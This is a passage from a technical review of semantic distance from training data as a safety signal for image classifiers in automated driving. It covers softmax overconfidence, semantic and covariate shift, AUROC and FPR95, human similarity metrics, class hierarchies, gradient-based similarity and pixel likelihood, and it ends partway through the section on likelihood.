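# Semantic distance from training data as a safety signal for image classifiers and other learned perception

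## What the score measures and why a perception system might need it

A semantic distance score estimates how different a new image is from a perception system's training images, based on what the images show rather than their raw pixel values. A perception system is a program that turns camera images into labels for other software to act on. For instance, a car's braking controller relies on labels such as "person" and "road". These programs tend to make more mistakes on images unlike their training images, often without warning, and the score is an attempt to provide that warning.

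### How a road-scene classifier learns, and from what

A road-scene classifier takes a picture from a camera behind the windshield and picks a label from a fixed list, such as car, bus, truck or person. Some classifiers label the whole picture. Object detectors draw a box around each thing they find and label the box, and segmentation networks label every pixel. Much of the evidence from driving concerns detectors and segmentation networks, but all three face the same difficulty.

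Nearly all such classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, start out random. For each image the network produces one number per label, $f_1$ to $f_K$. The softmax formula then turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

The network's confidence is the largest share it assigns to any label. People label the training images in advance, and the training program goes through them repeatedly, adjusting the weights a little each time to increase the correct label's share. No step in this procedure deals with kinds of images missing from the training set.

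Every collection of training images leaves out a great deal. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes the making of a widely used collection. The team drove a camera car through 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and fall, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the objects in 5,000 of the images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They used 30 classes, but the benchmark keeps only 19 because the rest are too rare. Choices like these determine the training distribution, which is the range of images the training data are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. Images from that range are familiar, or "in-distribution" in the research literature, and images from outside it are unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

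Developers measure accuracy on test images kept out of training. In the Cityscapes dataset, no city appears in both the training and test sets. This is stricter than a random split, but the test cities still share the camera, seasons and mild weather of the training cities. When Cordts and colleagues compared large cities with small ones, and one part of the map with another, performance varied by less than 1.5 percentage points. That result is reassuring only for mostly German streets in decent weather. *ACDC* (2021) presents a later dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. HRNet, a segmentation network, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Trained on Cityscapes alone, it scored 35.3% on the adverse-condition images and 20.6% on the night images. Trained on both datasets, it reached 74.8% on the adverse-condition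 images, so most of the loss came from gaps in the training data rather than from unreadable images.

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor alarm

A drop in accuracy would matter less if confidence dropped with it, but softmax doesn't guarantee that. Softmax values add up to 1 across the network's labels whatever the image shows, so a network without a label for dogs spreads its confidence over cars, persons and the rest. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, conclude that softmax values are not probabilities of being correct, because they assume a closed world, in which the list of labels is complete.

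There is also a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, its outputs, one number per label, are a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the outputs grow in proportion to the factor. A gap of 1 between two labels gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a weak condition that a normally trained network should meet.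 They add that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem explains a tendency of the architecture, but experiments on real photographs are needed to show whether it occurs there.

A detector can be wrong with high confidence. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, show a night scene in which a detector draws a nearly perfect box around a train but labels it a bus, with confidence 0.999. On average, how well confidence matches accuracy varies by detector. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and checked whether boxes with, say, 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy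 stayed below 0.03 in every kind of weather. For the other two, it was already 0.20 and 0.44 on clear days and grew in bad weather.

So a detector's confidence in the boxes it emits can stay fairly reliable when the weather changes. But a missed object has no box and therefore no confidence, as Li and colleagues point out, so measuring confidence alone can hide many misses. The smallest YOLO model found 49% of the buses on clear days and 9% at night (there were only 57), yet its confidence mismatch was slightly lower at night.

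### From an image to a distance

Hein and colleagues proved a contrasting result for an older design, the radial basis function network, whose outputs depend directly on the distances between a new input and the training examples. Far from all of those examples, the network assigns nearly equal probability to every label. A distance score provides a similar signal alongside a modern network, rather than as part of it.

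Distance between raw pixels is a crude measure of similarity, since two photographs of one street taken a step apart can differ at almost every pixel. Most methods therefore first pass the image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, or features in many papers. Removing the last step of a trained classifier, which produces the label numbers, leaves an encoder. Developers can also use a separate vision foundation model, a large encoder pretrained on broad image data for reuse in many tasks. Two common ones are CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Developers hope that images with similar content will have similar embeddings, however different their pixels.

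The distance score increases the farther the new embedding lies from those of the training images. In the simplest version, it is the distance to the nearest training embedding. The gate is a rule that compares the score with a threshold, which someone has to choose. The system uses the classifier's label if the score is below the threshold, but if the score is above it, the system rejects the label and uses a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to a person.

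### Semantic shift and covariate shift

An image can be unfamiliar because of what it shows, which researchers call semantic shift, or because of how it looks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that processes an image of a dog crossing the road after being trained on Cityscapes, a dataset with no class for dogs. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many detection datasets contain no electric scooter riders, so a detector would generally label such a rider a pedestrian.

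Covariate shift changes the appearance of images but not their content or correct labels. Examples include a familiar street seen at night, or at noon through an out-of-focus camera. Formally, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$, the relation between an image and its correct label, stays the same.

Both kinds of shift cause errors. When an object belongs to no class on the list, every label the classifier could give it is wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, concludes that the model should then make no prediction. Under covariate shift, a correct label exists and the classifier may well find it. In experiments by Mahin and colleagues, detection performance fell by at most 3% in fog, by 19 to 35% in rain and by 50 to 63% at night. A score that responded only to content would rate a night view of an ordinary street as familiar,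 and so fail to flag the condition in which these detectors did worst.

The boundary between the two shifts is less clear in practice than in their definitions. An overturned truck is a known class with unfamiliar attributes, and so is a pedestrian in winter clothes if the detector was trained in summer. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for these cases and call a new class "novelty". This report follows the broader and more common usage, in which semantic shift includes new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an image can be unfamiliar on both, such as a dog at night.

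### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Benchmarks usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images, compute the distance score for each, and report how well the score separates the groups. Suppose five familiar images (F) and five unfamiliar ones (U) receive these scores:

| Distance score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | F | F | F | F | U | U | F | U | U | U |

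AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. The five unfamiliar and five familiar images form 25 pairs. The unfamiliar images with scores of 8, 9 and 10 are each above all five familiar ones, and those with scores of 5 and 6 are each above four. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

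FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a gate wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones; lower is better. With only five familiar images, 95% means all five, so the gate has to accept everything up to 7, including the unfamiliar images at 5 and 6. FPR95 is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%. Both errors result from the one familiar image that scored 7. If it had scored 4.5, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0. AUROC partly hides such a case because it averages over every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 uses a single threshold, as a gate does.

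Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar images are, and they may be rare in use. If 10 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a gate that rejects 5% of familiar images and has an FPR95 of 40% will reject about 500 familiar images and 6 unfamiliar ones.

Papers differ in which direction their scores run. Some scores rise with distance from the training data, while others, such as confidence, rise with familiarity. Reading a score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.92 into 0.08. From here on, a higher score always means greater distance, whatever the original convention. The term "false positive" also varies. In FPR95 it means an unfamiliar image that the gate accepted, while in much of the safety literature it means a good output that the gate rejected.

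### Three questions about one image

A high score indicates that an image is unlike the training data. The gate then rejects the label, but the car may still be within the conditions its makers designed it for, and the label may still be correct. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to distinguish between images outside the specified operating conditions, images unlike the training data and images the model gets wrong. A Chinese sign is outside the specification of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is within the specification, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. A model may also fail on a sign that the training data do cover, because of how its developers tuned the training.

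Engineers call the specified conditions the operational design domain. For a car, these are typically limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road, and the system can often check them without analyzing the image's content, for example with a GPS receiver and a clock. Training data need not match the specification. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the 12,212 training images in a public dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft with the approach paths in their specification, and found that only about 64% of the images fell inside it.

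A distance score is meant to measure how similar an input is to the training data, and similarity is a matter of degree. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened small test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Whoever builds the benchmark has to choose the step at which the photographs count as unfamiliar. The line is clearer when unfamiliar images are those from new classes, but even then a picture can be so washed out that people would disagree on whether it still shows a dog.

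Error, by contrast, has a precise definition. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output equals the true answer, $\{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $f$ is the model and $\Omega$ the truth. But nobody has the true answer while the car is moving. Each model also has its own scope. Li and colleagues added simulated fog, darkness, rain and snow to the same road scenes and tested three detectors against one performance requirement. Of 4,201 combinations, the detectors passed 3,007, 2,266 and 489. Using one detector's map of passes and failures to predict another's gave the wrong result for 34.5% of the settings, compared with 0.95% using the detector's own map. A distance computed with a separate encoder is the same for every model trained on the same data, so it cannot reflect such differences.

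A distance computed in the classifier's own embedding can, at least in principle, be large because the image is unusual or because the model represents an ordinary image in an unusual way. Most researchers call methods that use such distances out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, but Dario and colleagues classify them as monitoring of model scope for this reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines scope differently. It counts an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features its output relies on, which is a condition on how the model works, not on whether its output is correct.

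These distinctions matter in practice. In the runway study, the detector erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues gave it one monitor for flight position, one for simple image statistics such as brightness, and one for the detector's internal features. Each monitor alone caught errors on 4.0% to 4.6% of all images. Together they caught 9.7%, more than twice what any one caught, so they were mostly catching different errors. Together they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of the images, a rate that Dario and colleagues consider too high for a safety-critical system.

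Research on distance scores divides the same way, so this report groups the evidence by how researchers obtained it. Human judgements are evidence about what "unlike" should mean. Controlled experiments and benchmarks test whether a score detects images that someone has designated as unfamiliar, and analyses of failure investigate why it sometimes does not. Testing whether the score predicts error requires comparing it with a classifier's actual mistakes. A good benchmark result is not enough, because classifiers get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a classifier often mislabels even some images in its own training set.

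## Human judgements and competing definitions of semantic distance

Measuring semantic distance requires deciding what counts as a difference in meaning, and there are four competing definitions. An image may be considered far from the training data if people judge it unlike the training images, if it shows a class missing from the training data, if it shows familiar things in an unfamiliar relation, or if the classifier processes it differently from the training images. Many images are far under all four definitions or near under all four, but some are far under some definitions and near under others, such as images of a person lying on a crosswalk, a dog crossing the street or a truck loaded with traffic lights.

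### Human similarity judgements

Human judgement is the usual standard for semantic distance because researchers can record which images people find alike without needing a theory of meaning. People struggle to score single pairs consistently, so most studies ask for comparisons. In a forced choice, participants pick which of two images is more like a reference image, and guessing would match their choice 50% of the time. In an odd-one-out task, they pick which of three images least resembles the others, and guessing would match 33.3% of the time. People also disagree with each other, so a metric shouldn't be expected to match their judgements 100% of the time. If 80% of people pick the same one of two images, two people chosen at random agree only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$).

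The best-known metric of this kind is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from 484,000 judgements. In the main task, participants looked at a patch of a photograph, 64 pixels wide and high, and at two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included blur, noise, color shifts, warping and the typical artifacts of image-processing networks. LPIPS passes both patches through an image classifier and compares the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer:

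$$D(p, q) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \left\| w_l \odot (p_{l,i} - q_{l,i}) \right\|^2$$

Here $p_{l,i}$ and $q_{l,i}$ are the two patches' normalized activations at position $i$ of layer $l$, which has $N_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to the human judgements and multiply the differences elementwise. Averaged over six test sets, plain pixel distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the time. Distances between activations from three ordinary classifiers, without any fitting to human data, matched 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, and people matched each other 73.9% of the time. The best of the three classifiers therefore closed about half the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. A network with random weights gained little over the pixel measures, so the benefit came from training on real images.

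LPIPS mostly measures appearance. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches to keep high-level meaning from influencing people's judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether such a metric needs a deep network at all, and cites earlier evidence that more accurate classifiers can make worse perceptual metrics.

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, studied whole images instead of patches. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each from a prompt naming a single category, so that the three images differed in things like pose, layout, color and number of objects. Over ten rounds of voting, they dropped every triplet on which participants disagreed, leaving 20,019 triplets with an average of seven unanimous votes each. The embeddings of DINO, an encoder trained without labels,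 agreed with participants on about 90% of these triplets. Three encoders combined agreed on 90.8%, and fine-tuning the combination on part of the data produced DreamSim, which agreed on 96.2% of held-out triplets.

That figure is high partly because the filter kept only triplets on which everyone agreed. The dataset also covers only differences within a category, so it doesn't test whether a dog is closer to a cat than to a truck. The same fine-tuning reduced agreement with people on THINGS, an older dataset of odd-one-out judgements across categories. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making a quick judgement attend to appearance more than to category. If so, asking people does not by itself define semantic distance, because their answers depend on how they are asked.

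In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected people's odd-one-out judgements for three kinds of image triplet: images from broadly different categories, images from a single category, and two images from one class with a third from another, to test a class boundary. They then checked how often widely used encoders chose the same image as most people.

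| Triplet | Encoders as released | People with each other | After fine-tuning on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and encoders trained on captions by matching | 89.2% | up to 93.2% |

Some models score above the human figure because the correct answer is the majority vote, so a model that has learned the typical answer will beat a typical individual. ViT-B, a standard image classifier, scores only 36.1%, barely above guessing. In its embedding, lizards lie close to plants and fruit that share their texture, color or background.

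An encoder can be very good at telling whether an image belongs with a class even if its distances between unrelated things mean almost nothing to people. This matters less for a gate with a single threshold than for a system that uses the size of the score, for instance to choose between slowing down and stopping. If the training set contains only vehicles, a lizard and a banana should both lie beyond the gate's threshold, and it doesn't matter which lies farther.

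Newer models have only partly narrowed this gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images, did about as well as or slightly better than the better encoders, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six encoders, including the recent DINOv3, and found that agreement with people was generally lower for broad categories than for fine detail. They also had 377 people locate or describe individual features of these encoders. Features were easier to interpret in encoders that matched people's broad categories better (a rank correlation of 0.84 for locating them, though with only six encoders). Interpretable features would help an engineer explain a false alarm. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, had 115 volunteers choose the more similar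 of two pairs of words or images. The volunteers' choices agreed only partly with those of all 12 embedding models tested, five of which accept images.

### Tversky's case against a single distance

Better training may be unable to remove some of the disagreement between metrics and people. In "Features of Similarity" (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements do not behave like distances. A mathematical distance is symmetric, so $d(a,b) = d(b,a)$, and obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$. Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, which violates symmetry. Against the triangle inequality, he observed that Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia hardly resemble each other. A truck loaded with traffic lights poses the same difficulty,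 since it resembles both a truck and a set of traffic lights, which hardly resemble each other.

Tversky proposed to compare lists of features instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one side has lower it. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, features peculiar to $a$, the thing one is asking about, count for more. Suppose that a training set contains ordinary pedestrians and a new image shows someone carrying a ladder. The ladder is peculiar to the new image and weighs heavily. If the training set contained only people with ladders and the new image an ordinary pedestrian, the same difference would weigh less. A symmetric distance between the two images gives one number for both situations,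 although a detector might well cope better with the second.

Similarity judgements also depend on context. When Tversky asked which country was most like Austria, the most common answer was Sweden if the other choices were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other choices were Sweden and Norway. With images, the context can be the aspect that people have in mind. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million odd-one-out votes on generated triplets, with separate questions about overall similarity and many specific aspects, including color, pose, lighting and background. Two voters answering the same question agreed 67.5% of the time. LPIPS gives the same number whatever the question, and its choice matched a random voter's 46.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for DreamSim. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the question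 in words and matched 58.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these votes and brought it within 2.8 percentage points of human agreement. The model still mixed up aspects. When the aspect was "number of objects", it rated a pair of ducks closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of anything else.

None of this rules out distances altogether. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict human judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, applied a related idea to current encoders. Their similarity between images $i$ and $j$ in the context of an image $c$ is

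$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c \, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are adjusted embeddings and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. In one of their examples, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a deer as context, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, presumably because the other two show animals. A version of the model without context grouped the canoe with the cart, as vehicles, and picked the dog. Adding context raised accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped with every encoder tested, including those already fine-tuned on human judgements. A score that uses one fixed embedding and one fixed formula has in effect chosen its context in advance, usually without anyone deciding what that context should be.

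### Class membership and class hierarchies

Defining semantic distance by class membership avoids most of these difficulties. An image is near if its class was in the training set and far if it was not. Anyone can check this by comparing the image's class with a list of the training classes, which is a large part of why people who build benchmarks like the definition. But it doesn't allow for degrees of distance, so for a classifier trained on pedestrians and cars, a person on an electric scooter is as far away as a whale.

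A class hierarchy makes semantic distance a matter of degree. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree of "is a" relations, such as "a dog is an animal" and "an animal is a living thing." *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) applies three standard measures to this tree. The first counts the nodes on the shortest path between two words. The second, Wu-Palmer similarity, is twice the depth of the words' closest shared ancestor divided by the sum of the words' own depths. The third, Leacock-Chodorow similarity, is $-\ln(L/2D)$, where $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $D$ is the depth of the whole tree.

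A small invented tree has four levels. "Object" divides into "living thing" and "artifact". "Living thing" divides into "person", which contains pedestrian and cyclist, and "animal", which contains dog. "Artifact" contains "vehicle", which contains truck.

| Compared with "pedestrian" | Nodes on the path | Wu-Palmer | Leacock-Chodorow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
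| Truck | 7 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

All three measures give the same sensible order. If the tree's editors inserted "mammal" and "canine" between "animal" and "dog", the path from pedestrian to dog would grow to seven nodes, making the dog as far away as the truck. Wu-Palmer similarity would fall only to 0.40, which still places the dog nearer than the truck. Both measures would change even though the images had not, because they depend on how many words the editors chose to include.

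The list of classes has the same weakness. *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) notes that one common dataset has the class "cat" and another has "tabby cat". A program that compares the names will treat a tabby as an unfamiliar class for a classifier trained on cats, and benchmarks do contain images mislabelled this way. On the road, a scooter rider is familiar if the list has one class for all people, but new if it has separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists.

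A hierarchy is also hard to use in practice because it gives distances between words, and a new image has no word attached to it while the car is moving. Another program has to work out where in the tree the image belongs. *ProHOC* (2025) trains a classifier for every level of the hierarchy and combines their probabilities, so that it can assign an animal of an unseen species to the right higher node instead of to a general category of unfamiliar things. For a car, "a person of some unknown kind" would be much more useful than "unfamiliar". But this method also depends on trained networks, which may fail on unfamiliar images as the original classifier does.

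### Familiar things in unfamiliar relations

No test of class membership would flag the truck loaded with traffic lights, because trucks and traffic lights are both in the training set. A detector that labels both is correct, but the result is dangerous if the planning software then treats the lights as signals that apply to the road. Under the composition definition, the image is far from the training data because of how the truck and the lights relate to each other.

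One way to make this exact is to describe each image by triples such as (traffic light, mounted on, pole) and count how often each triple occurs in training. But the 19 classes of the Cityscapes benchmark and only ten relations give $19 \times 19 \times 10 = 3{,}610$ possible triples, many of which will not appear in 5,000 street images. Most of the missing triples are harmless or absurd. A bicycle on the roof of a car may be missing from the training data, just as a traffic light on a truck is, but the bicycle calls for no special response. Counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on what the self-driving car will do with the information.

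Human judgements of similarity reflect composition to some extent. Li, Groos and Bent cite research in which people comparing two things gave more weight to matching relations than to surface features. It is less clear whether metrics fitted to human choices do the same. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim tracked foreground objects closely, though it also responded to layout and color. A metric that depends mainly on which objects are present would change little if a traffic light moved from a pole to a truck bed. Because robots encounter such odd scenes, some researchers have used language models instead.

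### Similarity inside the classifier

Human judgement, class lists and triples all leave out the classifier itself. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines similarity entirely through the network. Two images $x$ and $x'$ are similar for a network if a training step that slightly raises its output for $x$ also raises its output for $x'$, and not similar if the output for $x'$ stays the same. When both outputs rise, the network is using the same weights in much the same way for both images.

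Write $f_\theta(x)$ for a network with a single output and weights $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ is the list of numbers that state how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. To raise $f_\theta(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, one can change the weights by

$$\delta\theta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

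The output for $x'$ then changes by approximately $\varepsilon \, k^N(x, x')$, where

$$k^N(x, x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

A network with two weights illustrates this. Its output is $b + wa$, where $a$ is a single measurement from the image and $b$ and $w$ are the weights, so its gradient is $(1, a)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ for an image with $a = 0$ and $(1, 1)$ for an image with $a = 1$. A gradient step that raises the output for the first image by $\varepsilon$ raises $b$ by $\varepsilon$. This also raises the output for the second image by $\varepsilon$, so the similarity is 1. A gradient step that raises the output for the second image by $\varepsilon$ raises $b$ and $w$ by $\varepsilon/2$ each. Only the change in $b$ affects the first image, so the similarity in that direction is 0.5.

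This measure is therefore asymmetric, as Tversky found human similarity to be, though here the cause is the different lengths of the gradients. Charpiat and colleagues also give a symmetric version, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$k^C(x, x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\| \, \|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\|}$$

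The similarity $k^C$ lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.71 in the example. Its complement, $1 - k^C$, can be used as a distance. For a classifier with several labels, the same method gives a small matrix for each pair of images, and the similarity is the average of the matrix's diagonal.

LPIPS also compares activations, but its weights are the same for every pair of images. The gradient formula weights each activation in proportion to its effect on the output for the two images being compared, so a strong activation that doesn't affect the output contributes nothing. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, the formula also sums contributions across positions before comparing them. Two images can then count as similar at an early layer even if the same details are in different places, so the measure may miss some unusual arrangements.

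Adding $k^C$ over the whole training set gives a rough count of an image's neighbors, and a low count means that the image is far away. To save compute, the normalized gradients of the training images can be summed once and stored. A new image then needs only its own gradient and one dot product with the stored sum, although both vectors have as many entries as the network has weights.

The evidence for the measure is still thin. In a toy problem where a network had to reproduce a wave, the number of neighbors fell as the wave became faster and the network had to separate nearby inputs more finely. On satellite images, the measure's nearest neighbors for a residential area were other residential areas, while a perceptual distance similar to LPIPS returned images that made no sense as matches. That comparison rests on a few displayed examples. Charpiat and colleagues also mention patches that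 the measure rated as similar for no reason a person could see.

### Three images ranked four ways

Suppose a network learns to recognize pedestrians from 1,000 daytime photographs. In 940 of them a person is walking on a crosswalk, and in the other 60 a person is standing on a sidewalk. The network then receives three new images: a shop mannequin in a long coat standing on a sidewalk, a dog walking on a crosswalk, and a person lying on a crosswalk.

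Most people comparing the pictures as wholes would probably rank the mannequin nearest, because it looks like a pedestrian at a glance, then the lying person, then the dog. In the class hierarchy, the lying person is at distance zero, the dog is five nodes from "pedestrian", and the mannequin, which is classed under "artifact" and "figure", is seven. A comparison by composition considers only what the main figure is doing and where. Walking on a crosswalk occurs 940 times, standing on a sidewalk 60 times and lying on a crosswalk never, so the dog is nearest and the lying person farthest.

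The gradient measure depends on what the network has learned. Because the training set has so many crosswalks, the network might rely on white stripes and moving legs. As an illustration, we can reduce each gradient to three invented numbers, for stripes, legs and clothing. A typical training image has (2, 2, 1), the dog (2, 2, 0), the lying person (2, 0, 1) and the mannequin, whose coat hides its legs, (0, 0, 1). The distances from the typical image, $1 - k^C$, are 0.06 for the dog, 0.25 for the lying person and 0.67 for the mannequin.

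| Definition | Nearest | Middle | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Mannequin | Lying person | Dog |
| Class membership | Lying person | Dog | Mannequin |
| Scene composition | Dog | Mannequin | Lying person |
| Gradient similarity | Dog | Lying person | Mannequin |

The rankings all differ, and a gate that rejects only the farthest image would reject the dog, the mannequin or the person lying down, depending on which definition its designer chose.

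### Which definition a safety engineer needs

One argument for measuring similarity in the classifier is that a car is at risk when its own classifier makes a mistake, and different classifiers fail on different images, as Li, Cao and colleagues found with driving detectors. A distance that ignores the model can't account for this. It will also react to differences that don't affect the output, such as the color of a coat, causing needless rejections that reduce availability. Tversky's work also supports this approach, because if similarity always depends on context, the classifier's task is a more relevant context than volunteers' casual impressions.

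The main objection is that a distance taken from the classifier misses the same differences between images that the classifier misses. Charpiat and colleagues proved that, for ordinary networks with one output, two images with a similarity of exactly 1 must receive the same output, but that output need not be correct. In the example above, the network confuses the dog with a pedestrian because of the stripes and the legs. For the same reason, the dog's distance is only 0.06, the lowest score in the example, although a warning would be most useful for that image.

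A measure tied to the model also changes whenever the model does. Charpiat and colleagues trained three networks on the same satellite images, correcting the labels between rounds, and the distribution of similarities between one patch and the rest changed each time. An engineer would have to reset the threshold after every update. Class lists and scene descriptions stay the same when the model is retrained. They exist before any model does, so they can guide data collection, and an outside assessor can check them by looking at the images.

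Part of this dispute comes from confusing the task with the model. The task is what the car has to do, and it stays the same when the network changes. It can also settle questions that the model-independent definitions leave open. Whether scooter riders need their own class depends on whether the car should respond to them differently from pedestrians, perhaps because they move faster. A traffic light on a truck matters because it could trigger the wrong maneuver, unlike a bicycle on a roof. To specify and collect data, an engineer needs a definition that depends on the task but not on the model. Definitions based on classes and relations come closest when those are chosen by the response they require from the car.

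The choice is harder for the gate, since it exists to catch one particular model's errors. A reasonable compromise would be to compute distances in a separate encoder, which need not share the classifier's blind spots, and weight its dimensions by their importance to the driving task, much as Born and colleagues weight them by a context image. The weights would need data on which differences matter for driving, which general similarity judgements do not supply. Volunteers could sensibly judge a mannequin to be more like a pedestrian than a person lying in the road is, even though whether something is a person matters more for braking than its posture.

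## Experiments with pixel-level distance and likelihood

The simplest distance between two images treats each image as a list of pixel values and takes the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. It needs no encoder or definition of meaning. For example, in a row of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, a striped image is (0, 1, 0, 1). Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the original by 1 at every pixel, so the distance is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. A uniform gray image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), differs from the original by 0.5 at every pixel, so the distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$. By this measure, the striped image is closer to uniform gray than to the same stripes shifted by one pixel.

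The problem extends beyond stripes. For any collection of images, the mean squared distance between two random members is twice the mean squared distance from a member to the average image. Averaging many photographs gives a gray blur, and a camera in dense fog also produces a nearly uniform gray picture. A gate based on pixel distance could therefore rate the foggy picture as more familiar than a sharp photograph of an ordinary street.

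### Fitting a density to pixels

A more ambitious idea is to learn which combinations of pixel values are common. A density model is a function $p(x)$ that assigns a number to every possible image and integrates to 1 over all of them. Training raises $p$ on the training images, and because the total is fixed, $p$ has to fall elsewhere. An unfamiliar image should therefore get a low density, or "likelihood", so $-\log p(x)$ can serve as a distance score. Christopher Bishop suggested using density models this way in 1994. By 2018, generative models (networks that can produce new images like their training images) seemed good enough to try it on photographs.

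Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such models often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of color values in the image, so a lower number means a more likely image. These are the averages for Glow, a generative model of the type called a normalizing flow:

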